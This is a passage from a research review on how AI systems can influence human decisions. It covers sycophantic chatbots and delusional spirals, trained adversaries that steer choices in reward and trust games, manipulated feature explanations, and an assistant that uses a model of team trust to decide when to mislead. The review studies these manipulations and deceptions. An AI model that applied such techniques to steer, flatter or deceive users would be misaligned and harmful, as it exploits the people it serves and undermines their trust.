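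*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the analogy with *folie à deux* because, in the classic form, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone without it, and a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. The paper also points out that nobody has systematically diagnosed the people in the reported cases, so it is unclear what most of them suffer from and hard to say which conditions increase the risk.

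Real conversations give some support to the idea of a loop. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. An automated classifier labelled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. In a related study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages.

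Mehta and colleagues compared a statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other with one in which chatbots had no influence on users. The two-way model fitted better, and the difference was statistically significant. But with so many messages, even a slight improvement would be significant, and this one was about 1% of the log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit. The study also could not test causation, because inducing delusions in an experiment would be unethical, so it shows only that one message helps predict the next. All 19 people had severe episodes and chose to donate their chats, so the results cannot show who is vulnerable.

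The simulations leave out the strongest overall influence in these conversations, the effect of the chatbot's own delusional messages on its later ones. That effect had a half-life of 2.5 turns. A user's delusional message also had a large effect on the chatbot's replies, but that effect halved within half a turn. Chandra and colleagues' bot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so it would drop a delusion as soon as the user expressed doubt. A real chatbot may keep returning to the delusion. If so, long conversations are riskier than the simulations predict, and starting a new one may help, provided the chatbot keeps no memory of the old one.

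### Tests with other users

An experiment with a broader group of people found the opposite of a spiral. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone and others after chatting for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbots were sycophantic: 62% of the considerations they raised supported the person's leaning. Even so, chatting narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen.

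Instructing the chatbots to be more sycophantic raised the supporting share to 77%. The gap was then about the same as with no chat, so sycophancy had an effect, but not enough to drive people apart. Naive users in the model by Chandra and colleagues would have moved apart. If an impartial chatbot would support each side equally, a supporting share of 77% corresponds roughly to π = 0.54. In the model, once π exceeds 0.2, a single round widens the gap between a user who is 60% sure of the false claim and one who is 40% sure.

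Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to be biased in their favour and allow for it, while still learning from the information it gives. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbots made people more accurate. The gap also narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly, which fits with users learning from experience how far to discount agreement. But the conversations were short and concerned unfamiliar decisions, and an average over 1,510 people could hide a few who would spiral in a longer conversation about a belief that mattered to them.

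A warning does not seem to have the same effect as experience. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw the same warning plus a statement of the harm this can do. The warnings changed how people viewed the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The simulated informed user most easily detects a chatbot that always takes the user's side, so the warnings should have worked especially well here. Their failure to reduce the chatbot's influence counts against using the simulated user as a guide to real behaviour.

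Checking answers against other sources offers more protection in the simulations, but how much depends on which answers people check. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), Cheng and Reshidi model a company that wants its chatbot to appear as reliable as advertised to users who do not know how reliable it is in their field. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shifting some answers toward what users already believe. People who check only surprising answers therefore give the company a reason to make its chatbot more sycophantic, and they don't check the agreeable answers that could contribute to a spiral.

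## Experiments in which an algorithm arranges payoffs to steer people

Several teams have tested payoff schedules on people in the game that Dan and Loewenstein used for their simulated learners. The player makes 100 choices between two options. Each option carries a payoff on exactly 25 trials, and a trial can have a payoff on both options, one or neither. After each choice, the player learns whether it earned a payoff of one cent, but not what the other option would have paid. The designer's score is the share of choices that go to the target option.

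Both options must carry the same number of payoffs, so the target is no better for the player than the alternative, and the designer can control only when the payoffs occur. A player who always chooses the target earns 25 cents, one who chooses at random earns 25 cents on average, and a player can earn more only by switching at the right moments. The researchers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them another 40 cents for taking part. The players did not know that anyone was trying to steer them.

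### The contest between fixed schedules

There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the payoffs in advance, far too many to try on people. A designer can search them with a mathematical model of the player, or rely on psychological intuition. Dan and Loewenstein launched the Choice Engineering Competition in 2019 to find out which works better. Entrants could submit a fixed schedule or a program that placed payoffs in response to the player's choices. The organisers published data from 400 people who had played under various fixed schedules, to help entrants tune their models. In the competition, 3,521 people each played under one entry, and the organisers assigned more players to the entries that were doing best.

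Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that a schedule built on the CATIE model (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration) won the fixed-schedule track. It did significantly better than schedules built on Q-learning or on intuition alone, according to the Hebrew University press release *Beyond intuition* (2025). The CATIE schedule drew about 65% of choices to the target, judging by the margins that Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report for their own entries in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*.

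CATIE combines four tendencies. The simulated player sometimes repeats its last choice (inertia), sometimes tries the other option (exploration), and sometimes reacts to whether recent payoffs have been rising or falling (trend). The fourth tendency is to look for patterns (contingent average). *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues, 2017) explains how this works in an earlier model by Plonsky and others. The player looks at the last few outcomes, recalls earlier times the same sequence occurred, and picks the option that had the highest average payoff immediately afterwards.

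Suppose the target option pays on every second choice. The expectation of a Q-learner with α = 0.3 settles into a cycle of 0.59 just after a payoff and 0.41 just after a miss, so it is highest when the next choice of the target will pay nothing. A player who computes a contingent average from the last outcome alone learns to expect nothing after a payoff and a full payoff after a miss. If a designer wants to place a payoff on the alternative where the player will not find it, the best time with the Q-learner is right after the target has paid. That is the worst time with the second player, who then expects nothing from the target. People in the snack experiment by Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues also tended to switch right after a payoff.

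Experiments give some support to the idea that people learn this way. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017), which introduced CATIE, analysed large sets of learning experiments and found that a rare success affects later choices in waves. People are fairly likely to take the same risk again on the next trial and least likely on the one after. The likelihood then rises for about 15 trials before falling again. In a Q-learner, the effect of a single payoff only fades. Feher da Silva and colleagues had 84 young adults repeatedly predict which of two outcomes would come next, with one occurring at random 70% of the time. They estimated that 85% of participants looked for patterns and thought each outcome depended on the previous one or two. But this search reduced performance by only about 6%, compared with 19% for exploration and 13% for giving too much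 weight to recent outcomes. Looking for patterns may be very common without being the main influence on what people choose.

### A reactive schedule built on patterns

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues built RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), a program that reacts to the player and is based on the search for patterns. According to their blog post, *Behind RaCaS*, lab members trying out fixed schedules kept saying that they had worked out the logic behind the payoffs. The team suspected that feeling able to predict the payoffs was attractive in itself, and designed the program by hand to provide that feeling.

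At first, every second choice of the target pays. This changes to every third choice from the 12th trial, every fourth from the 26th and every fifth from the 41st. The intervals then shorten to every fourth choice from the 61st trial and every third from the 81st. The player can therefore work out a rule, see it confirmed a few times and then discover that it has changed slightly. If the player tries the alternative, the sequence stops and resumes only when they commit to the target again. After ten unpaid choices in a row, the program switches to an easier version to win the player back.

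The program must also place 25 payoffs on the alternative. It hides as many as it can by putting them on trials where the target is also due to give a payoff, since a player who has spotted the pattern is unlikely to switch away from the target on those trials. It puts the rest at the end of the session.

RaCaS drew 69.8% of choices to the target, more than any other entry in either track. The team had entered two slightly different versions, which scored 70.4% and 69.2% with 262 players in total, so the result held up in a near-repeat of the experiment. Players' preference for the target grew over most of the session. As they chose the alternative less often, the program could hide more of the alternative's payoffs, and when they did choose it they often got nothing. This made the alternative seem worse, although it carried just as many payoffs.

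RaCaS was the most effective schedule but also one of the worst for players, who earned about 25 payoffs on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Players under the other entries averaged about 29. Under RaCaS, those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time earned 28, while the rest earned 24.6.

It is less clear that the pattern itself was responsible. RaCaS also delivers payoffs early, hides the alternative's payoffs and reacts when players leave, and any of these could influence a player who didn't care about patterns. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a reactive schedule did just as well against Q-learners, which cannot recognise patterns. To isolate the effect of regularity, researchers would have to compare RaCaS with a version that places the same number of payoffs at irregular intervals. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call for experiments that vary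 the degree of regularity. They also note that they cannot tell from their data whether players liked being able to predict payoffs, felt in control or wanted to avoid risk.

### Opposite conclusions from one competition

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein conclude that quantitative models are ready for use in shaping behaviour. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that a good qualitative idea can do better, and that models based only on learning from payoffs may be incomplete. Both conclusions come from the same competition but rest on different comparisons.

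In the fixed-schedule track, no entry could react to the player, so the comparison is fair. It gives good evidence that CATIE is a better guide to people's choices in this game than Q-learning. The evidence that CATIE is better than intuition is weaker. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's best fixed schedule, designed by intuition, scored about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner. This appears to conflict with the press release, unless the release compares CATIE with the intuitive entries as a group. Even a clear win would partly reflect the skill of the teams rather than the quality of their approaches.

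RaCaS beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points. RaCaS was based on intuition and the fixed schedule on a model, but only RaCaS could react to the player. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, the ability to react added six points on its own, so it could account for the whole advantage. The fairest comparison would be between RaCaS and a reactive schedule built on CATIE.

Although the two camps reach different conclusions, CATIE and RaCaS both assume that people look for regularities in the payoffs they receive. The camps disagree mainly about whether expressing that assumption as an equation helps a designer.

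### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had already tested a reactive schedule built on a model of people, though not as part of the competition. They used the same game, pay and online platform. They modelled the player with a recurrent neural network, as in the snack experiment, instead of writing equations.

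Their method has three stages:

1. They trained a network of ten units to predict the choices of 484 people who had played under schedules that did not react to them. This network is the learner model, and the researchers froze it once it was trained.
2. They trained a second network, which they call the adversary, to place payoffs while the learner model played the part of the person. The adversary earned a point each time the learner model chose the target, and it improved by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps. People could not have played that many games.
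3. They tested the adversary on new people. The learner model no longer made any choices. It followed each person's choices and payoffs and updated its internal state, which the adversary used to decide where to place the next payoffs.

The 157 new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the learner model, so about three quarters of the simulated shift away from 50% carried over to people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the players in the two stages may have come from different populations. The adversary may also have exploited flaws in the learner model that people do not share.

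The result is almost the same as the 69.8% for RaCaS. The two experiments were separate, so a small difference would mean little, but neither approach appears clearly better. Two PhD students working from an idea about patterns did about as well as a neural network trained on data from hundreds of people. The network's advantage is that it can be retrained for another task without anyone needing a new idea.

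To find out how the adversary worked, Dezfouli and colleagues examined simulated games against the learner model. The adversary typically began by assigning a run of payoffs to the target. This is a sensible way to start because the outcome of a person's first try has a substantial and lasting effect on their later choices. Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein (2013) found this effect in an analysis of more than 200,000 choices, reported in *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning*.

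Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary paid out less often there, which saved payoffs for later with little effect on choices. It used up the alternative's payoffs on trials when the player was unlikely to see them. If the player switched to the alternative, the adversary briefly increased the payoffs on the target to bring them back. Paying out less often generally makes people choose an option less overall. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013) found that people who had received only occasional payoffs for an option were more likely to keep choosing it after the payoffs stopped. But they had chosen it less while the payoffs were still coming, and this decrease was much larger than the later increase.

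The adversary's most inventive tactic exploited a simulated player's tendency to alternate. After trying the alternative and getting nothing, this player usually went back to the target on the next trial. The adversary learned to put a payoff on the alternative on that trial, so the player kept missing it by one trial.

### When the model of the learner is wrong

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learners. They generated choices from 1,000 simulated Q-learners, fitted a learner model to them and trained the adversary against that model, without building in any knowledge of how Q-learning works. The Q-learners chose the target 73.4% of the time. The adversary's tactics differed from those it used on people. In the first half it gave the target only a few payoffs, which was enough to keep the Q-learner choosing it 70–80% of the time as long as the alternative gave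 none. Towards the end it used up the alternative's payoffs while rewarding the target more often to cancel their effect.

The researchers then swapped the two adversaries. The one trained for people steered the simulated Q-learner to the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one trained for Q-learners steered the model of people there only 58.1% of the time. Both figures come from simulations, since no real person faced the adversary trained for Q-learners.

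| Schedule | Player | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, built on CATIE | People | about 65% |
| RaCaS, reactive, designed by hand | People | 69.8% |
| Adversary trained for people | People | 70% |
| Adversary trained for people | Learner model of people | 76.4% |
| Adversary trained for people | Simulated Q-learner | 55.2% |
| Adversary trained for Q-learners | Simulated Q-learner | 73.4% |
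| Adversary trained for Q-learners | Learner model of people | 58.1% |

Relative to a 50% baseline, the adversary trained for people lost about 80% of its effect when used on Q-learners, and the one trained for Q-learners lost about 65% when used on people. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, schedules built on CATIE likewise barely moved a Q-learner. Someone who relies on a textbook model of learning to steer people may therefore have little effect. This may be because people remember more than a Q-learner does. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* found that a successful model of human choices needs several flexible memories of past events.

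The failure to transfer also limits what a researcher can conclude when steering fails. If a schedule does not change someone's choices, that person may be hard to steer, or the schedule may suit a different kind of learner.

### Steering mistakes and trust

Dezfouli and colleagues applied the same method to two other tasks. In the first, called go/no-go, people saw 350 shapes in quick succession. They had to press the space bar for the common shape, which made up 90% of the total, and not press it for the rare one. The adversary set the order of the shapes to cause as many mistakes as possible. It was open-loop, so it received no information about how a given person was responding.

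The learner model, trained on data from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order, made more mistakes on the rare shape as the session went on. The adversary therefore moved the rare shapes towards the end, but spread them out because people would be more alert if the rare shapes all came together. The 139 people who saw this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for the random order. The difference is statistically significant but small, about two extra mistakes in 350 trials. The two groups played at different times, so other differences between them may have contributed to this result. On the other hand, the researchers left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so they may have excluded the people whom the adversary affected most.

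The other task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the player receives 20 units of money and can invest any part of it with a trustee. The experimenter triples the investment, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play against a trustee that repaid at random, and found that people generally invested more after a generous repayment. They fitted a learner model with only three units to this data and used it to train two adversaries to play the trustee. One was trained to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds, and the other to make both sides' total earnings equal.

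The selfish adversary, which 209 people faced, repaid a lot at first, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% of the tripled amount to encourage them. It earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary.

The fair adversary, which 155 people faced, left a significantly smaller gap between the two sides' earnings than either of the others. It too had to build trust, because of how the game works. If the player invests x units and the trustee returns a fraction r of the tripled amount, the player ends the round with 20 − x + 3rx and the trustee with 3x(1 − r). The two are equal when

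r = (4x − 20) / 6x

To equalise earnings, the trustee must return a third of what it receives when the player invests 10 units, leaving both with 20, and half when the player invests 20, leaving both with 30. But if the player invests fewer than 5 units, the trustee earns less than the player even if it returns nothing. The fair adversary therefore repaid generously in the early rounds to raise investments enough that it could equalise earnings. In those rounds, it looked much like the selfish adversary.

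Both adversaries used the same model of people and differed only in their objectives. A regulator who examined only the learner model could not tell which adversary a company was running. Early generosity would not distinguish them either, since both adversaries began that way.

### Choosing helpful nudges

A model of the decision-maker can also help make decisions easier. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) uses a model of limited attention, which assumes that people make the effort to find information only when it seems worthwhile. In this model, a nudge makes some information easier to find than the rest, without changing the options.

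In their experiment, a player chose between six options, each of which paid one of three prizes depending on the colour of a ball drawn from a lottery machine. The player could see how likely each colour was, but many of the prizes were hidden. Revealing one took up to four clicks, which made the player's effort visible, and the player lost a point for each click. Revealing all the hidden prizes took 36 clicks on average, and the algorithm could remove a total of six.

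To decide which discounts to offer, the algorithm simulated the player. The simulated player revealed a prize only if the expected benefit to its next decision was greater than the cost, as if it had to choose an option immediately afterwards. Because the algorithm had access to all the hidden prizes, it could calculate which ones the simulated player would reveal under a given set of discounts, which option it would choose and how many points it would have left. The algorithm then searched for the discounts that led to the best result. For example, if the best option owed its value to one large hidden prize, the algorithm might make that prize free to reveal.

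Callaway and colleagues recruited 150 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person solved some problems with discounts placed by the algorithm and others with the same total discount placed at random. People earned 89.66 points per problem with the algorithm's discounts and 81.55 with random ones. Nearly all of the gain came from choosing better options, and about half a point came from spending fewer points on clicks. Because the total discount was the same, the improvement must have come from where the algorithm placed the discounts.

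A simpler rule can achieve much of this benefit. In a later version of the task, from *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023), players began each problem with six prizes already revealed. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports that people earned 163 points when the six were random and 175 when the model chose them. They earned 170 when three were random and the other three were the most extreme values in the table, so this rule of thumb produced more than half of the model's benefit. Similarly, an intuitive schedule came close to CATIE in the competition.

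The same method would work for someone with other aims. Callaway and colleagues give a formula for an algorithm that tries to maximise the chance that a person picks a particular option. The algorithm would make that option's strengths and the other options' weaknesses easy to discover, but would reveal only true information. They did not test this version on people. They also warn that their model leaves out what people may infer from a nudge. Someone who guesses why a piece of information is so easy to find may discount it.

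Cherep and colleagues tested AI agents with several nudges from this line of research, so their results can help check whether a language model could stand in for people when a designer tests a nudge. People chose an option 88% of the time when it was preselected, compared with 51% when it was not. Stronger reasoning models such as GPT-5 did not differ significantly from people, but GPT-4o and several other models chose the preselected option every time, so a designer who tested the nudge on one of them would have overestimated its effect on people.

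### How far the results carry

Players in the choice game had little reason to think hard about each choice, because being steered by RaCaS cost them only around three or four cents compared with the other entries. But higher stakes might not protect people much. *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2022) used a similar game with 100 choices and payoffs that weren't manipulated, and found that people tried the worse option too often and that raising the stakes made no significant difference. The stakes were higher in the trust game, where each unit was worth a cent and a player who never invested would take home two dollars, but the selfish adversary still succeeded.

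A larger problem is that players could judge the options only by their payoffs, with no earlier preference for either one, no outside information and nobody to ask. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, most of them in more realistic settings, which found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for unpublished results, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to expect a shift of 20 points when people choose between products or political parties they already know.

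In some respects, however, the game understates what a steerer could do. A real platform can give the target more payoffs and the alternative none, rather than the same number to each, and it can continue for much longer than 100 choices.

None of the experiments tested whether a warning would help. A player who knew that both options had 25 payoffs would have good reason to check a neglected option near the end of the game, because RaCaS puts the payoffs it could not hide there. Players who explored late found some of these payoffs. But a vague warning that someone may be trying to influence the game would not tell a player when to switch.

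Players also varied widely around these averages. For RaCaS, the reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one player in eight would have chosen the target no more than half the time. Those players were not necessarily resistant by nature. Each choice affects which payoffs a player sees next, so early luck can lead two identical learners to choose differently, and nobody measured what each player would have done under an unsteered schedule. All the players in the choice game were online workers, who may click through a repetitive task differently from people making decisions they care about.

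The learner models are trained only on data from unsteered people, so their predictions may be little better than guesses for the unusual sequences of payoffs that an adversary can produce. If a model wrongly predicts that some of these sequences work, an adversary trained against it will learn to use them. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to reduce the problem. They also suggest testing the adversary on people, adding the results to the training data and repeating the process until the behaviour matches the predictions. They expect this to work in many cases but did not try it. A laboratory would have to recruit new participants for each round, whereas a platform that already adjusts what its users see collects the data it needs as they use it.

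## Experiments in which a model of the user shapes an AI's advice

An adviser can steer someone without controlling payoffs, by choosing what to recommend, how to word or explain it, and when to risk being wrong. But people who take advice also learn how good the adviser is, so a model that predicts their choices has to account for their trust in the adviser as well as their experience of the task.

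### Learning the task and the adviser

One way to model this is to run two copies of the learning rule side by side. Chang (2025), in *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames*, did so for a game in which players choose between a green and a blue card after hearing an adviser's recommendation. One copy tracks the cards and the other tracks the adviser:

V_card ← V_card + α_card(payoff − V_card)

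V_follow ← V_follow + α_adviser(accuracy − V_follow)

The payoff is 1 if the card wins and −1 if it loses, and accuracy is 1 if the advice was right and −1 if it was wrong. The softmax rule turns each set of values into a probability of choosing the recommended card. P_cards is the probability based only on experience with the cards, and P_adviser the one based only on the adviser's record. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, combines them:

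P(follow the advice) = ω × P_adviser + (1 − ω) × P_cards

Suppose the adviser's record favours following the advice (P_adviser = 0.8) but the player's experience favours the other card (P_cards = 0.3). The player follows the advice 40% of the time when ω = 0.2 and 60% of the time when ω = 0.6. Someone trying to steer the player could therefore try to change the adviser's record, the payoffs, or the weight ω.

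Chang tried to change the weight through wording. In the first experiment, 38 students made 100 choices with an adviser who was right 60% of the time. The adviser named either the card that would win or the card that would lose. Students followed the first kind of advice 78% of the time and the second kind 70% of the time, although both carried the same information. In a second experiment, some students could only gain money and others could only lose it. Those who could only gain followed positively worded advice about 14 percentage points more often than negatively worded advice. Wording did not significantly change how often those who could only lose followed the advice, although their fitted ω was slightly higher for the negative wording.

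The fitted weights are hard to take literally. In the first experiment, ω averaged 0.18 for positive wording and 0.12 for negative wording. If the adviser's mistakes were unrelated to the cards, a player with ω = 0.18 would follow the advice at most about 62% of the time, far less than the 78% that Chang observed. The printed formula may partly explain this mismatch, because it subtracts the adviser's term when the advice is to pick blue, which can produce a negative probability. The difference between the two wordings in how often students followed the advice is therefore firmer evidence than the fitted parameters. That difference may arise simply because advice about which card to avoid takes an extra step to act on. The paper also reports the size of the second experiment inconsistently, with 74 participants in the abstract and 39 in the methods section.

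In Chang's game the adviser's accuracy never changed. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014) had introduced a model of how people learn from advisers whose intentions do change. The study paired 32 men as players and advisers. The player predicted the colour of a lottery draw, using a pie chart that showed the true odds and a recommendation from the adviser, who had better information. The adviser earned a bonus if the player's score ended in certain ranges, so he sometimes had a reason to help and sometimes a reason to mislead. Players knew that advisers had their own incentives, but not what those incentives were.

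The model has three levels: whether the current piece of advice is right, how inclined the adviser is to help, and how quickly that inclination changes. At the upper two levels, the player revises a belief by

change in belief ∝ (precision of the new information / precision of the current belief) × prediction error

where precision is the inverse of uncertainty. A player who thinks the adviser may be changing sides becomes less sure of the current belief and so learns faster from the next mistake. This model described the players' choices better than the Rescorla–Wagner rule, whose learning rate is fixed.

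On average, players gave the advice a weight of 0.39 and the pie chart the rest. The weight depended on the adviser. It was 0.54 for one player with a consistently helpful adviser and 0.12 for another with a consistently unhelpful one. Each player met only one adviser, so a low weight may reflect a bad adviser rather than a sceptical person.

Nine of the 16 advisers helped at first and misled later, like the selfish trustee in the trust game. Their players noticed the change and adjusted. Only three advisers won the larger bonus, and all three had given confusing advice from the start. With so few advisers this is only suggestive, but it may be hard to exploit players by first winning their trust when they know the adviser has hidden motives.

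### Trust in an AI adviser

In these models, trust changes only when people find out whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much finding out matters. They instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for assigned answers to reasoning questions. Students discussed four questions with it, then a fifth on which it always disagreed with them.

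The third experiment had 420 students. Its fifth question was one that each student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. Jones and colleagues varied whether the AI was right or wrong on the first four questions, and whether students saw the correct answer after each one. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer after the last conversation.

| | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
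|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row is not statistically significant. Without feedback, four wrong answers did not protect students from being misled by a fifth. Trust also started high and fell when students saw mistakes. A fitted model would therefore need a high starting value for the adviser, not the neutral zero in Chang's equations.

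Jones and colleagues did not fit a learning model, but one of their comparisons shows a limit of the equations above, which have no term for the quality of an argument. Some students had a conversation, while others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. When students saw the correct answers, a good record made hints more persuasive too (25% against 6%), which fits a model that tracks only how often the adviser is right. But conversations changed 42% of final answers overall, while hints changed only 17%.

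People can also learn how to read an AI's stated confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, modelled this with a straight line on the log-odds scale, where log-odds(p) = log(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds(perceived accuracy) = b + w × log-odds(stated confidence)

The intercept b is baseline trust, and w is how strongly the person's trust depends on the AI's stated confidence. Both change after each answer in proportion to the prediction error. In the experiment, 200 people judged on 50 trials whether a simulated AI had correctly said which colour of dots was more common. The colours were equally common, so only the stated confidence could help them judge.

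People began with too much trust, treating an AI that reported 50% confidence as right about 65% of the time. They soon adjusted to an overconfident AI, and their judgements improved from 55% correct in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, they improved only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them never really learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. People can apparently correct for an adviser that overstates its confidence, but many struggle with one that is more confident when it is wrong, even with feedback after every trial.

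The same recommendation influences some people more than others, and standard models may be wrong about whom it influences most. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people looked at photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person pictured was to be over 21, before and after seeing an AI's opinion. They changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a firm belief, and hardly at all when it agreed with a belief they already held fairly strongly. When the AI's opinion was "over 21", estimates hardly changed if they had started at about 62% or higher.

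A Bayesian model, even one that allowed for common errors, fitted these data worse than two alternatives. In one, called weighted inertial updating, people move part of the way to the nearest belief that fits the recommendation. Suppose the AI's opinion is "over 21", which fits any belief of 50% or more, and people move a quarter of the way. The table compares this rule with Bayes' rule when the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

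| Belief before the AI's opinion | After, by Bayes' rule | After, by weighted inertial updating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 42.5% |
| 70% | 78% | 70% |

In the simulations of an agreeing chatbot, every agreeing report multiplied the user's odds by 1.5. If people treat a chatbot's agreement as they treated the AI's opinion in this experiment, repeated agreement would make them confident much more slowly than in the simulations. But the AI in this experiment gave a one-line opinion about a stranger's age, whereas a chatbot can offer new reasons each time it agrees.

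To use such models on an individual, an assistant would have to work out how that person learns, which may be difficult from a short history. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI, saw whether it was right and reported how reliable they thought it was. In 67% of trials, the report did not change. On average, people revised their reports about half as far as a Bayesian would, but when they did change a report, they moved it nearly as far as a Bayesian would. The unchanged reports may partly reflect how people use a rating scale, since a belief can shift slightly without changing the report.

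Larger surprises were more likely to change a report, but AI literacy, enjoyment of thinking and general trust in automation did not predict which people never changed their reports during a task. Biswas and colleagues also simulated people with known learning rules and tried to recover the rules from ten trials each. They identified the right rule between 4% and 60% of the time, most often for simulated people who never updated.

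### Altered explanations

An assistant can change the reasons it gives for a recommendation without changing the recommendation itself. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested this on four yes-or-no tasks: whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a text is biased and whether it is toxic. Participants saw an AI's prediction and an explanation that scored how much each feature of the case, such as age or occupation, contributed to it. They then made the final decision.

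Li and Yin first recorded how people responded to randomly altered explanations and to ordinary ones made by two common methods, SHAP and LIME. For each task, they trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation. They then searched for explanations that would make the network predict a chosen decision, but whose scores still added up in favour of the AI's prediction. New participants saw either these explanations or ordinary ones.

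The harmful aim was to make people treat two groups differently, for example by judging that men earn more than $50,000 and women do not. Li and Yin measured unfairness as the gap between the groups in false positives (wrongly answering yes) and in false negatives (wrongly answering no). The helpful aim was to lead people to the answer given by a method that combines human and AI judgements, which is usually more accurate than either alone.

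| Task | People in training data | Accuracy of the learner model | Harmful aim | Helpful aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 74% | Less fair, p < 0.05 (82 people) | More accurate (77 people) |
| Reoffending | 80 | 79% | Less fair, p < 0.05 (92 people) | More accurate (84 people) |
| Biased text | 72 | 65% | Less fair, p < 0.01 (71 people) | More accurate (69 people) |
| Toxic text | 42 | 76% | Weak evidence of less fairness, p < 0.1 (65 people) | No significant change (46 people) |

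The comparison groups had 59 to 89 people for each task and type of ordinary explanation. The unfairness appeared in false negatives in the biased-text task and in false positives in the other tasks. In the toxicity task, people given ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

Li and Yin show the sizes of these effects only in charts and report significance levels in the text, so it is hard to tell how much harm or benefit to expect. The evidence of harm was strongest for biased text, even though the learner model was least accurate there. A learner model may therefore not need to predict individual decisions very well to find explanations that shift decisions on average.

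Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything wrong, because their ratings of usefulness, transparency and other qualities did not differ significantly between altered and ordinary explanations. Participants were not asked whether they had noticed a manipulation, and each saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. The ratings show that the altered explanations seemed about as good as ordinary ones, but they don't measure what share of people noticed the manipulation.

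The experiment also does not show how much the learner model contributed, because Li and Yin compared their explanations only with ordinary ones. Giving more prominence to sex or race in every explanation, without modelling anyone, might have increased bias just as much. They also recruited participants for the helpful aim in a separate round, so those participants may have differed from the comparison groups.

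As in the trust game, the same learner model was used for both a harmful and a helpful aim. To catch the harmful use, a regulator would do better to check whether an explanation matches what the AI system used to make its prediction, which requires access to the system. Checking only that the explanation supports the prediction would not work, because the altered explanations were designed to pass that check.

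### A team assistant that works against its team

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested an adversarial assistant in a trivia game with 25 teams of three students. In each of 25 rounds, the students answered a question on their own, saw the AI's answer, discussed the question and divided points among themselves and the AI according to whom they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to those who answered correctly. The students saw the correct answer after every round.

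For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and right 75% of the time. In the remaining 15, it used a model of the team's trust to decide when to mislead. Twelve teams faced an assistant with a hand-built cognitive model, which predicts trust from the adviser's past successes and failures:

expected trust = (1 + w_s × successes) / (2 + w_s × successes + w_f × failures)

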